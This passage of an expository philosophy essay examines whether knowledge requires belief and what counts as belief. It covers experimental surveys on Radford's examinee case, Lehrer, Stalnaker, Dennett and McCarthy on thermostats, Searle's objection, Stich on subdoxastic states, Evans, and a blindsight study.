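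Radford thought that Jean knew the date of Elizabeth's death because he remembered it. Yet Jean hardly seems to have *believed* that she died in 1603. Armstrong replied that the case was too unclear to test a theory of knowledge, and Radford answered that perhaps it was clear.

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, tried to get past this stalemate by asking people without philosophical training. They offered passers-by on the University of Wisconsin at Madison campus a candy bar for filling in a questionnaire. Each person read one of five stories and said either whether the character knew something or whether the character believed it. Thirty people answered each version.

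In one version of Radford's case, Kate has memorised the date of Elizabeth's death. With a minute of the exam left, she panics, her mind goes blank, and she writes "1603", thinking she is guessing. In another case, Jamie has just watched a horror film in which aliens hatch in taps, and shouts when a friend turns on the kitchen tap. Juliet, a professor, has good evidence that student athletes are as capable as her other students, and says so, but still treats them as less intelligent. Tim angrily denies that his wife is having an affair, despite two years of clues and a confession. Ben has read that a bridge is closed, but he is enjoying his music and drives towards it.

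| Character | Said the character knows | Said the character believes |
|---|---|---|
| Kate (exam) | 87% | 37% |
| Jamie (film) | 83% | 30% |
| Juliet (athletes) | 63% | 23% |
| Tim (affair) | 87% | 67% |
| Ben (bridge) | 67% | 50% |

Across the five stories, 77% attributed knowledge and 41% attributed belief. The gap was statistically significant for Kate, Jamie and Juliet taken separately, but not for Tim or Ben.

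Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel tested whether people avoid "believes" when they could say "knows", as one avoids saying "some" when one means "all". They changed Kate's answer to 1613, which is wrong and so cannot be something she knows. Only 27% said that she believed it, so the availability of "knows" does not seem to explain the low figure. Another result is more awkward for their view, because 77% said yes when asked whether Kate *thought* that Elizabeth died in 1603. They suggest that people took "thought" to mean something like "guessed". Mark Phelan repeated the Kate experiments and found 50% for the "thought" question and otherwise similar results.

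They aim to show that knowledge without belief is not an eccentric idea, so philosophers who reject it need an argument. They do not claim that the majority is right. They also offer an explanation, taken from Gilbert Ryle, in which "know" describes a *capacity* to get things right and "believe" describes a *tendency*. Someone may be able to juggle six balls yet drop them on most attempts. Similarly, Juliet can act on what she has learned about athletes but tends not to.

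### What the surveys measured

Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, began by strengthening the result. In the original survey nobody answered both questions, so it could not show that any individual would attribute knowledge and deny belief. They asked the same people both questions about Kate, and 18 of 35 said that she knew the date and did not believe it.

They then argued that the question was ambiguous. People know that 7 + 5 = 12 while they are asleep, so the belief that knowledge requires must be standing belief, not occurrent belief. In their view, Kate has the standing belief, because the date is in her memory and guides her "guess", and only panic keeps her from recalling it properly. Similarly, a fragile glass wrapped in packing material is still fragile, even though it does not break when hit.

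To bring out this sense, they added a note to the question about belief, explaining that it was enough for Kate to have the date stored in her mind, whether or not she could retrieve it. With this note, 61% attributed both knowledge and belief, and only 20% attributed knowledge without belief. But the note comes close to defining belief as holding information, which is the point in dispute, so it is not surprising that most people who said Kate knew the date also said she believed it.

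Another of their experiments avoids this difficulty. They added a classmate, Dave, who had studied just as hard and was sleeping through the exam. Asked whether Dave believed that Elizabeth died in 1603, 83% of people said yes. The same people then answered the plain question about Kate, and 47% attributed both knowledge and belief to her, while 19% attributed knowledge alone. This is better evidence that many of the original answers were about what Kate was thinking at the time. Juliet's case is different because her problem is not a passing panic. Rose and Schaffer suspect that disapproval of her prejudice affected the answers, and they found that people attributed knowledge at different rates when the story was about a professor who was merely absent-minded.

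Ambardekar tries to repair Radford's example to avoid this reply. Saraswati's textbooks do not give the year of Elizabeth's death, but she reasons from clues about a French explorer and sees that they point to 1603. She suspends judgement because one of the links is not quite certain, but writes down 1603 because she has to write something. Her conscious reasoning explains her answer, so there is no need to posit a hidden belief. However, the example requires her evidence to be just good enough for knowledge, and arguably she only comes to know the date later, when she looks it up in the library.

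Stories about people can't show what readers would say about something that may not have beliefs. Murray, Sytsma and Livengood (2012), in *God Knows (But does God Believe?)*, used four further studies to argue that philosophers should not assume that knowledge requires belief. Their stories included a cash register, God, and a border collie called Cassie who barks four times when asked what 2 + 2 is. Buckwalter, Rose and Turri (2015), in *Belief through Thick and Thin*, report that 28% of participants said that Cassie knows that 2 + 2 = 4 but does not believe it. Of those who said she knows it, 53% did not say she believes it.

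Buckwalter and colleagues explain such answers by distinguishing *thin* belief from *thick* belief. To believe something thinly is only to represent it as true and store it as information. Thick belief also involves something like emotionally endorsing it, saying that it is so, or acting on it. They argue from their five experiments that ordinary speakers take knowledge to require only thin belief. This would explain why people deny that Kate believes the date, but the definition of thin belief combines two different things. Taking something to be true is an attitude, but storing a representation of it need not be, since someone who remembers a novel stores a great deal that they do not believe. If storage alone is enough for thin belief, the claim that knowledge requires thin belief is easy to defend, but it no longer distinguishes Cassie from the cash register.

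### Having the answer and knowing that it is right

The epistemologist Keith Lehrer, in *Theory of Knowledge* (1990), denies that having correct information is enough for knowledge. Someone who looks at a stopped clock at noon, when it happens to show noon, gets the time right but does not know what time it is. Lehrer argues that even if the clock is working, a person with no idea whether it works has received correct information but does not know that it is correct, and so does not know the time in the sense that interests Lehrer. Dretske's account is more permissive because it does not require the believer to have reason to trust the clock.

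Lehrer treats Radford's case in the same way. Mattey (2002), in *Lecture Notes, Lehrer's Theory of Knowledge, Chapter 2, Truth and Acceptance*, sets out the argument Lehrer has to answer: the examinee knows the correct answer, which is that Elizabeth died in 1603, so he knows that Elizabeth died in 1603. Lehrer grants that the examinee knows the correct answer, but only in the sense that a lucky guesser on a quiz show does. It does not follow that the examinee knows *that* the answer is correct. He once knew the date and still has the information, but he has lost the knowledge.

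Lehrer supports this with an example adapted from Armstrong, in which a man's memory leads him to insist that Elizabeth died in 1306. We can explain his answer by his memory without saying that he knows anything, and Lehrer thinks the same explanation works for the man who says 1603. Mattey objects that the two men still differ, because only the second uses his memory competently. That seems right, and the difference makes it natural to say of Jean that "he knew it all along".

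Lehrer holds that small children, animals and telephones that store numbers may all possess information without knowing that it is correct, because they have no conception of the difference between correct information and misinformation. This standard is demanding, since a two-year-old who watches a ball roll under the sofa and crawls after it seems to know where it is, even if she has no idea of misinformation. Lehrer does not quite deny this. He says that his dispute with those who call such cases knowledge is verbal, and that he is concerned with the kind of knowledge that science and law depend on.

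His distinction does show what the controller's supposed expertise on itself lacks. By the engineers' definition, the controller knows that it knows that the tank is not empty, but it cannot consider whether the sensor is working or doubt a reading.

### In what sense the controller knows

Even if Kate and the others show that knowledge does not require belief, they are poor precedents for counting the controller as another example. If Ryle's distinction is right, they have the capacity to use what they have learned but not a steady tendency to do so. The controller does have a steady tendency, since it shuts the valve whenever the reading is "high". If it believes nothing about the tank, there must be a different reason. And even if Kate doesn't believe that Elizabeth died in 1603, she believes that there was a Queen Elizabeth, that she is sitting an exam and that she has a minute left.

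Under Halpern and Moses's definition, whether the controller knows that the tank is not empty depends on how the sensor works, not on what people find convenient to say. An engineer who assumed that a high reading let the controller know that the level was 3 would be making an ordinary mistake about the system. The definition therefore differs from much casual talk about computers, which may attribute knowledge only in a manner of speaking, as when people say that a car that won't start "doesn't like" the cold.

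More plausibly, "know" has an informational sense, meaning roughly "be in a state that guarantees". The engineers' attributions are literally true in this sense. But bolts also know things in this sense, and every component knows all of arithmetic, so it differs from ordinary knowledge in more than the absence of belief. Knowledge in the ordinary sense may still require belief.

This also removes a reason to credit McCarthy's thermostat with a belief. Even with its wires cut, the thermostat knows in the informational sense that the room is too cold, but that doesn't settle whether it believes this.

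## Belief as information that guides action

A thermostat with cut wires still carries the information that the room is too cold, but it no longer turns on the heat. Many philosophers think a state counts as a belief because of what it does. On their view, a belief is a state that holds information and, together with the believer's desires, guides behaviour. The believer does not also need language or concepts.

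### Maps to steer by

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey compared beliefs to maps in a 1929 paper, reprinted in his *Philosophical Papers* (1990). *The Next Swan* quotes his description of a belief as "a map of neighbouring space by which we steer". A map doesn't determine where a walker goes. Two people with the same map may set off in opposite directions, one towards the pub and one away from it. Someone who wants a drink but doesn't know where the pub is may not find it.

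Godfrey-Smith (2020), in *Materialism, Then and Now*, places this interaction of belief and desire at the core of the mind and credits Ramsey with seeing clearly in 1926 how to model it. Explaining action by this interaction also avoids Ludwig's difficulty about tying a belief to one movement, because what a belief leads someone to do depends on what they want.

Ramsey's approach also covers partial belief. He measured the strength of a belief by what the person would do because of it, rather than by how strongly they feel it. Suppose a walker can get home in one hour over a bridge, but will need five if the bridge is down and she has to turn back. Another path always takes two hours. If she gives the bridge a probability *p* of being down, her expected time by that route is 1 + 4*p* hours, which is less than two when *p* is below 1/4. So if she only wants to minimize her expected time and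 she heads for the bridge, she is more than three-quarters confident that it is standing.

Ramsey limited beliefs of this kind to those that people hold consciously, in words or images. He set them apart from habits that also steer behaviour, such as an animal's avoiding food it has learned is harmful. David Armstrong, who according to *Atheism, Agnosticism and Theism 2* credited his view to Ramsey, explained the map without mentioning words. Armstrong (1973) says in the conclusion of *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* that the basic elements of the map represent things of a certain sort because they come from the believer's capacities to act selectively towards things of that sort. For example, an element of a dog's map might stand for cats because it comes from the dog's capacity to treat cats differently from other animals.

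A map shows particular things in particular places, so it is hard to see how it could show that *all* adders are venomous. Armstrong treats general beliefs as dispositions to extend the map by a rule. These are dispositions in the same sense as brittleness. Someone who believes that all adders are venomous will mark a snake as venomous when they learn that it is an adder.

The map comparison is less helpful in explaining how beliefs guide action. A walker has to read a map to use it, which requires beliefs about what its symbols mean, but nobody inside the walker's head reads those beliefs like a second map. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers who take beliefs to be internal representations may disagree about what else a being needs in order to believe something. Robert Stalnaker's definition of belief in *Inquiry* (1984) focuses on how belief guides action and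 doesn't mention a map.

### Acting as if something were true

For Stalnaker, someone believes that *P* if they are disposed to do things that would tend to get them what they want in a world where *P* and their other beliefs were true. Suppose a man wants a beer and goes to the fridge. That would get him a beer if there were one in the fridge, so, given his other beliefs, he counts as believing that there is one. He would still count as believing this if his flatmate had already drunk the last one, so the definition allows for false beliefs.

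Stalnaker correspondingly defines wanting something as being disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Since belief and desire are each defined in terms of the other, the definitions don't explain belief in non-mental terms, and one trip to the fridge doesn't settle what the man believes. He might want lemonade and believe that there is lemonade in the fridge. His other behaviour and the source of his state narrow this down. If he is in that state because he saw someone put beer in the fridge, it is more plausible that he wants beer and believes that there is beer in the fridge.

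Stalnaker takes the content of a belief to be a set of possible worlds, where a possible world is a complete way things could be. The content of the belief that there is beer in the fridge is the set of worlds in which there is. Suppose we care only about whether there is beer in the fridge and whether the shop is open, which gives four kinds of world. The man has ruled out the two kinds without beer but has no opinion about the shop, so two kinds remain. If he learns that the shop is shut, only one remains.

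Under the engineers' definition, knowledge also rules out possibilities, but never the actual one. The man's beliefs depend on which possibilities his actions are suited to, and these may not include the actual one.

Stalnaker's definition places no conditions on how the believer thinks of things. We use the words "beer" and "fridge" to pick out a set of worlds, but Stalnaker accepts the consequence that a creature could act in ways suited to those worlds without having our concepts. The definition also makes contents coarse. "7 + 5 = 12" and every theorem of geometry are true in every possible world, so they all have the same content. Stalnaker replies that a student who doubts a theorem is in effect unsure whether certain words express a truth, which is a fact about words that could have been otherwise. The reply is ingenious, but the student's doubt seems to be about triangles rather than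 words.

### Two counterexamples

Byrne argues that Stalnaker's definition credits people with beliefs they don't have. Suppose a woman correctly believes there is beer in the fridge, she may drink it and the fridge is nearby. All her other beliefs are true, and she is disposed to act in ways that get her what she wants. Unknown to her, Stalnaker once owned the fridge. This makes no difference to anything she wants, so her actions would succeed in a world in which her beliefs are true and Stalnaker once owned the fridge. By the definition, she believes that he did, though the thought has never occurred to her.

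One could try to repair the definition by taking all her beliefs together, so that she believes whatever is true in every world where her way of acting would tend to get her what she wants. Her trip to the kitchen would succeed whoever had owned the fridge, so she no longer counts as believing that Stalnaker owned it. But if someone told her that he had and she believed it, her trip would still succeed either way, so the repaired definition would miss a belief that she has. To distinguish the two cases, we would have to ask what she would do if she had other desires, such as a wish to buy a philosopher's fridge. This is difficult because such a wish might lead her to find out who had owned this one.

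Byrne's other counterexample is a belief that the definition leaves out. A despondent man believes that he is not disposed to act in ways that satisfy his desires. He is wrong, since he feeds himself and gets to work on time. But if his belief were true, he would not be disposed to act in ways that satisfied his desires, so the definition implies that he does not believe it. One could exclude beliefs about one's own success from the definition, but people have such beliefs, and they would then need a separate account.

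Stalnaker himself had said that the definition would need to be more sophisticated. Byrne doubts that the general approach is right. Being cylindrical disposes a piece of metal to roll when it is lying on its side, but its shape is not a disposition. Similarly, believing that it is raining may dispose people to take umbrellas without *being* a disposition to do so.

### When is it worth saying that a thermostat believes something?

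McCarthy's case for attributing beliefs to thermostats in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* also links beliefs to goals. He distinguishes whether attributing a belief to a machine is legitimate from whether it is useful, which critics tend to conflate. The attribution is *legitimate* when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and *useful* when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine.

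McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature, off when it is a degree above, and otherwise leaves the heat as it is. He credits it with three possible beliefs about the temperature and the goal that the room should be OK. He then assesses these attributions as a set. Among other things, the beliefs should be consistent, change sensibly with new information, and lead to actions that serve the goal. There should also be no more beliefs than are needed to explain what the system does. This requirement rules out beliefs for stones, because a stone does nothing and we can explain its behaviour just as well without them.

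The thermostat passes these tests, but McCarthy concedes that the benefit of ascribing beliefs to it is modest. The benefit is greater when we consider thermostats in general, because they measure temperature by different mechanisms, but we can ascribe the same three beliefs to all of them.

Talk of beliefs also becomes more useful when several devices interact. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house became too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold, or whether the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken. A controller's attempt to shut off the hot water had failed because a valve was stuck. Asking what each device believed let him distinguish a faulty reading from a faulty valve before he knew how the devices worked. Similarly, when a shared computer won't run someone's program, a technician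 can ask whether the system believes that the user's quota has run out, often without knowing much about its code.

Ordinary people also find it useful to describe machines as having beliefs. McCarthy (1983) copied the instructions for an electric blanket into his notes. The makers told customers that a control left on a draughty window sill would "think" the whole room was cold and make the bed too hot.

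### Prediction as the test

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) argues that a believer is anything whose behaviour we can predict often and reliably by taking the *intentional stance*, which means treating it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will do what would get it what it wants if its beliefs were true. Dennett contrasts this with two other ways of predicting behaviour. In the *physical stance*, we predict what something will do from the laws of nature, as a physicist might. In the *design stance*, we predict from what it was designed to do, which is how most people can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

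Dennett's lectern example shows why reliable prediction alone isn't enough for belief. If we suppose that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we can correctly predict that it will not move. But we already knew that it wouldn't move, and chose the belief and desire to fit, so attributing them doesn't help us predict anything new.

In one example, Mrs Gardner answers the phone, greets the caller as "dear", asks whether he is really bringing the boss to dinner, and tells him to pick up some wine. A listener can predict that within an hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. A Martian who knew only physics could make the same prediction, but would have to calculate the path of every vehicle on the way, including one that nearly hits the car at a junction.

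Dennett argues that the Martian would miss something real by relying on physics alone, so its success doesn't show that people have beliefs only in the eyes of observers who can't do the physics. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martian can predict each movement of the broker's fingers and vocal cords. But the broker could have placed the order in countless other ways, with the same effect on the market. We can see what these ways have in common only by describing what the broker believes and wants. Although we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, whether it works is an objective matter.

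Dennett is willing to say that a thermostat believes the room is too cold, but thinks this description credits it with too much, since it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. Attached to different equipment, the same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its "belief" is only that some A is too F. Suppose the thermostat also had an eye that could recognise shivering people, enough knowledge of geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is cold, and the ability to buy its own fuel. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs that the system could do without internal changes, until it makes sense to say that it has beliefs about heat and about this room. Dennett sees no "magic moment" at which this happens. On this view, a system can have beliefs without having concepts, which come with richer connections to the world.

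Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter condition, that explaining a creature's behaviour by what it wants and thinks should unite behaviour that no single mechanism explains. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many stimuli, and probably no single mechanism explains exactly that range of behaviour. In a simple thermostat, the bending of one metal strip explains everything that a belief that the room is too cold would explain. McCarthy could answer that the belief unites thermostats with different mechanisms, but that is a reason to use one description for many devices. Bennett's condition requires variety in the behaviour of one creature, and it gives a better reason for treating a dog differently from a thermostat.

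### Searle's objection

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, thinks McCarthy's claim discredits any theory that implies it. He says the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, so a theory that denies this is false. Beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious, and none of these descriptions fits a thermostat, which he calls a hunk of metal on the wall. His target is "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind. If thermostats have real beliefs, he says, then "the mind is everywhere", and strong AI cannot explain how a mind differs from a liver. Searle acknowledges that he is asserting this rather than arguing for it.

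He explains why people talk as if machines had beliefs. Tools serve our purposes, so we naturally describe them in the mental terms we use for ourselves, as when we say that an automatic door knows when to open. He regards this as metaphor. He argues that whether something has a mind must depend on the thing itself, because otherwise anyone could choose to treat hurricanes as having minds and people as lacking them.

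McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, replies that he never said all machinery believes things. Light switches and telephones don't qualify, because saying they believe something is not the best way to express what anyone knows about them. But it is useful to tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot. He compares the thermostat to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would need a number system just to count sets with no members or one, but a number system without 0 and 1 would be awkward.

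The comparison explains why a theory of belief might include trivial cases, though it doesn't show that the thermostat is one. The rest of the reply also has a weakness, because McCarthy's test depends on how *someone's* knowledge is best expressed, and Searle's complaint was that having a mind can't depend on an observer. Dennett has a better answer, because the patterns that the Martian misses would exist whether or not anyone noticed them. A hurricane has no such pattern, so talking as if it had beliefs can't give it any.

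Searle credits dogs with mental states because we can't otherwise make sense of what they do, and because they are made of the same sort of stuff as us. Dennett could accept the first reason. He and Searle disagree about whether the second is needed, since Searle says he would stop attributing mental states to a convincing robot if he found that a formal program accounted for its behaviour.

### Fitting the pattern of a belief

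Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, treats reactions such as surprise as part of believing. A thermostat that "believes" the room is too cold will never be surprised to find it warm. He compares beliefs to character traits. To be hot-tempered is just to be disposed to get angry at small provocations, to cool off slowly, and so on. Similarly, to believe something is to match, well enough and in the right respects, the cluster of dispositions that people associate with believing it.

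He sorts the dispositions into three kinds, using the belief that there is beer in the fridge. Some concern behaviour, such as going to the fridge when one wants a beer or offering one to a guest. Others concern conscious experience, such as feeling surprised if there is no beer in the fridge. The rest are cognitive, such as concluding that there is beer in the house. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for the belief, and someone may have only some of them.

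Each disposition holds only if other things are equal. Joe may believe that the beer is there and still be too stingy to offer his guest one, lie about having any, or stay silent because speaking would set off a bomb. But if he denies having beer with no such excuse, that counts against his believing it is there.

This is a more recognisable picture of human belief than Stalnaker's definition, and it doesn't require every belief to affect whether people get what they want. But the phrase "people associate" makes the account depend on an observer again, because Schwitzgebel lets whoever attributes the belief judge which dispositions matter most in a given context.

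Byrne objects that someone could have all the dispositions without the belief. He imagines a woman who tells people that there is beer in her fridge in order to deceive them. She goes to the fridge when she wants a beer, but only because she keeps frosted glasses there. She silently says "There's beer in my fridge" to remind herself to keep up the lie. She also believes that there is Moosehead Lime in the fridge and that Moosehead Lime is a kind of beer, but has never inferred that there is beer in the fridge. If she opened the fridge, she would make that inference, so she would be surprised to find no beer there.

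Schwitzgebel can say that her lies don't show the relevant disposition, which is the disposition to say that there is beer *when one has not decided to lie*. Also, if she means to deceive people by saying that there is beer, she presumably thinks that there is none. She should then also be disposed to think "there's no beer in there really", which doesn't fit the pattern. Byrne could change the case so that she is bluffing and has no opinion either way. But then she is only one obvious step of reasoning away from the belief, and a philosopher who accepts tacit beliefs may say that she has believed it all along.

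Byrne also describes a case of belief without the pattern. A creature without language might believe that it is awake, but it can't say so, even to itself, and it can't be surprised to discover that it is asleep. If it also reasons badly, it has only a few behavioural dispositions left, too few to match the pattern in any ordinary sense. Schwitzgebel could reply that those few are the ones that matter for such a creature, but then the pattern does little to explain why the creature counts as believing. He could also doubt that the creature has this belief, since it may be awake without believing that it is.

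The accounts differ on whether the person who walks round a chair while sincerely denying that it is there believes that there is a chair. Walking round it would satisfy a desire to avoid a collision if a chair were in the way, so on Stalnaker's definition the person seems to have the belief. On Schwitzgebel's account, the person has one of the behavioural dispositions of someone who believes that there is a chair, but would say that the corridor is empty, be surprised to touch a chair, and never think of sitting on it.

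## Information a mind holds but does not believe

People rely on some information that they cannot report. An English speaker can tell at once that "The cat sat on the mat" is a sentence and "Cat the mat on sat the" is not, but usually cannot state the rule that the second one breaks. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich (1978) uses *subdoxastic* for states that help to cause beliefs but are not beliefs themselves. He complains that psychologists had ignored this distinction without explaining why it was safe to do so.

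### Grammar, dots and pupils

Grammar is one of Stich's three examples. People who have learned from a few cases what "grammatical" means can classify new sentences consistently, and they presumably believe their own verdicts, but they can't explain how they reach them. Something in their minds must hold information about the grammar of their language. Stich assumes for the sake of the example that it stores the rules themselves, though he doubts that it does.

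Julesz's experiments on depth give another example. He showed people random patterns of black and white dots on a 100 by 100 grid, with one copy for each eye. When the copies were identical, viewers saw no depth. When he shifted a patch of dots sideways in one copy, the patch appeared in front of or behind the rest, depending on whether he had moved it towards the nose or the ear. The patterns contained no other clue to depth, so the visual system must measure the disparity between the two eyes' images. The viewers believe that some dots look nearer than others, but they can't say why they believe this.

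Hess showed men two photographs of the same young woman, identical except that he had enlarged her pupils in one. The men regularly said she looked more attractive in that one, but they could not explain why, and most could not find any difference between the pictures. Something in them had nevertheless registered the size of the pupils.

Stich finds it intuitively obvious in each case that the underlying state is not a belief, though he admits that the intuition is weakest for the photographs. He then tries to work out what the intuition depends on.

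### Access and inferential integration

One mark of belief is *access to consciousness*. Normal adults who believe something will generally say so when asked, unless they have a reason to keep quiet or lie. Even someone who is temporarily paralysed will have a certain conscious experience when the question draws their attention to the belief. Nobody has such access to the stored rules of grammar. Stich remarks that writing a grammar would be far less work if people did.

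The unconscious beliefs of psychoanalysis look like an exception. Stich allows for them by adding the condition that no psychological mechanism is blocking the normal route from belief to awareness. He thinks we would be much more reluctant to accept beliefs that by their nature cannot become conscious.

Hess's photographs are a harder case, because some of the men might have noticed the pupils if Hess had asked about them. People are also unaware of most of their ordinary beliefs until something brings them to mind. Stich answers that a woman asked for her mother's maiden name recalls a belief she has had all along, while a man asked about the pupils looks again and forms a new belief, perhaps with the help of the earlier state.

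Stich uses his other mark, *inferential integration*, to explain why the earlier state was not already a belief. Given suitable further beliefs, almost any belief can help someone infer almost any other. Suppose you believe that if a certain rule *r* is part of English grammar, then the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. Suppose also that your mind uses *r* when you listen to English. You will not conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, because your mind does not combine the stored rule with that belief. But if you read in a textbook that *r* is a rule and believe it, you are likely to draw the conclusion, even if the textbook is wrong.

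The isolation also works in the other direction. Someone could come to believe that a dot lies further towards the nose on one retina than on the other because a trustworthy friend says so or an instrument shows it. But probably nothing that anyone believes can make the visual system itself register the disparity.

Stich allows that subdoxastic states can contribute to beliefs. Stored grammar, for example, helps people form beliefs about what others have said, perhaps by something like inference. But it contributes only to a narrow range of beliefs, and Stich does not say how narrow the range must be for a state to count as subdoxastic.

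Stich more tentatively suggests that a state represents the disparity between two images because it resembles the *belief* that there is such a disparity, for example in what causes it or in what follows from it. This matters for Dretske's project of explaining belief in terms of information. A theory that used Stich's notion of representation for the same purpose would be circular, because that notion already depends on belief.

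### Does the eye have beliefs?

Gilbert Harman, whose book *Thought* (1973) Stich quotes, did not draw such a line. People use cues such as overlapping surfaces and changes in texture to judge how far away things are. Harman finds it natural to call this inference, since we already say that computers infer things. He thinks inference also helps determine how things look, so he takes it to start earlier, with the stimulation of the retina. The perceiver uses these stimulations in inference as one uses beliefs, so Harman sees some reason to say that the perceiver believes them.

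Stich thinks psychologists have to find out whether perception works like ordinary inference, and that what we would naturally say has little bearing on this. He suspects the two may turn out to be much alike. If so, he would give up the principle that only beliefs can take part in inferences, whereas Harman would keep it and count many more states as beliefs.

Harman's choice of word would not remove the difference between the two kinds of state. Psychologists would just need a new name for the ones we now call beliefs. Harman also has trouble saying which beliefs the stimulations are. He agrees that a typical perceiver knows nothing about retinas, and suggests that what the stimulations represent may be impossible to put into words. Stich replies that their content is easy enough to state, and seems mysterious only if one insists that the perceiver believes it.

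### When the two marks come apart

Stich suspected that access and integration go together for a reason, but he did not know what it was. Declan Smithies, in a blog post also called *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, argues that access is what makes a state a belief. The post introduces his book *The Epistemic Role of Consciousness* (2019).

Smithies starts from the standards that apply to beliefs. It is irrational to believe something and also believe its opposite. But if a linguist's mind uses a rule while the linguist believes a theory that denies the rule, the linguist is wrong about grammar but not irrational. To find out whether access or integration explains this difference, he imagines cases in which someone has one without the other.

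Smithies holds that believing something is just being disposed to judge consciously that it is true when one considers it. Suppose a woman would judge that *r* is a rule whenever she considered the question. She also believes that if *r* is a rule, Chomsky is mistaken, yet she has no tendency to conclude that he is. She seems irrational, and Smithies infers that she does believe that *r* is a rule, although the state is isolated. Suppose a man has the same conditional belief and is disposed to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, but would not judge that *r* is a rule if he considered it. He also seems irrational, because he is drawing a conclusion from something he does not accept. Smithies infers that his state is subdoxastic, however well it combines with his beliefs.

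The man is hard to imagine in detail. If his stored rule combined with almost any belief, it would combine with the belief that if *r* is a rule, then the rule on page 40 of his textbook is correct. He would conclude that the rule on page 40 is correct, turn to the page, find *r* there and judge that *r* is a rule. Thorough integration therefore seems to give access to the stored information, which may be part of the explanation Stich wanted.

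In *Beliefs as Dispositions to Make Judgments*, Malmgren is not convinced that the woman is irrational if her state is isolated because human minds are built that way, as with stored grammar. This is because it is implausible that reason requires people to do something they could not do without substantially reorganising their minds. Smithies's real-life example of access without integration is Capgras delusion, in which people are convinced that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, such as their spouse. They are conscious of this conviction, but it tends to stay isolated from their other beliefs. Malmgren answers that an impairment is probably blocking inferences that the state would otherwise support. Stich made the same allowance about access to repressed beliefs.

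Malmgren also doubts that someone could believe something without any tendency to reconsider it in light of evidence. This seems right, because a person who kept announcing that *r* is a rule no matter what they learned, and did nothing else with it, would be closer to reciting than to believing.

### Evans on information and belief

Stich identified subdoxastic states by contrasting them with beliefs. Gareth Evans, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), started from information. Kelly explains in *What Makes Perceptual Content Non-conceptual?* that, for Evans, perception, memory and communication make up an *informational system* that connects people to the world, the past and each other. Evans thought it was a mistake to explain the system's states as a kind of belief. Animals also perceive and remember, and he wanted to reserve "belief" for a more sophisticated state connected with judgement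 and reasons.

Kelly points out that this rests on intuition. Someone who thinks that human perception is connected with reasons can say that animals perceive differently, or that they have sophisticated beliefs too.

Evans's informational states, unlike Dretske's signals, can be wrong. His model is a photograph of a red ball on a yellow square. According to Grush (2018), in *Understanding Evans*, the content of the photograph is only that something is red and a ball, something is yellow and square, and the first is on top of the second. Any such pair would fit that content, but the photograph is still *of* the ball that was in front of the camera, so we judge how well the camera worked by comparing the picture with that ball. If the ball was orange, the photograph misrepresents its color.

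Illusions give Evans a better argument. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. One still looks longer even after you measure them. Evans concludes that a person can be in an informational state without believing that the state is accurate. Kelly reports a test that Tim Crane based on this. You can sensibly say "I see one line as longer, but it isn't", but not "I believe that one line is longer, but it isn't".

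The illusion also shows that access has to mean more than awareness. Viewers are conscious that one line looks longer and can describe how it looks, but those who have measured the lines do not believe that it is longer. Stich's version of access handles this case because it depends on what people will assent to, and these viewers would deny that one line is longer.

Evans added that information belongs to a person, and not just to part of a brain, only if it serves as input to "a thinking, concept-applying and reasoning system", so that the person's thoughts and plans depend on it. He required the same of conscious experience. He thought creatures could have evolved to turn usefully towards sounds long before any consciously heard them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore reads him as treating perceptual states as unconscious until concepts are applied to them. His human example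 was *blindsight*, in which people with damage to the primary visual cortex may say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet do better than chance when they have to guess what is there.

Bermúdez and Macpherson, in *Nonconceptual Content and the Nature of Perceptual Experience*, think that Evans has the explanation backwards. They say blindsight patients can't use the information in their deliberations because they have no conscious experience of it, which gives no reason to think that a creature without concepts has no experiences. Evans also appealed to an intuition that whatever has experiences must have thoughts. Bermúdez and Macpherson reply that if "thoughts" means only thoughts made up of concepts, ordinary intuition does not support him, and if it means working out how to get what one wants, creatures without concepts can have thoughts too. They think information becomes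 experience when it comes in a form that can help start and control action.

They have a special reason to resist Evans, since they hold that only creatures with a language have concepts. If they are right, his condition implies that babies experience nothing. But it may still be a good condition for belief. A person cannot believe information that never reaches their thinking, whether or not they consciously experience it.

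### Guessing in the blind field

Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, tested SL, a 45-year-old woman who was blind on the right side because a stroke had destroyed her left primary visual cortex. While she looked at a central point, a stimulus appeared on her blind side for 72 milliseconds. She had to choose between two answers, such as red or green, and then say whether she had seen the feature or guessed. There were 320 trials for each feature.

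| Feature | Trials SL called guesses | Correct when guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Colour (red or green) | 99.4% | 60.4% |
| Orientation (vertical or horizontal) | 98.8% | 56.9% |
| Contrast (light or dark grey) | 56.3% | 61.0% |
| Direction of a moving bar | 90.0% | 55.3% |
| Direction of moving stripes | 98.4% | 53.3% |

Her guesses were significantly better than chance for everything except the moving stripes. By the usual definition she had blindsight.

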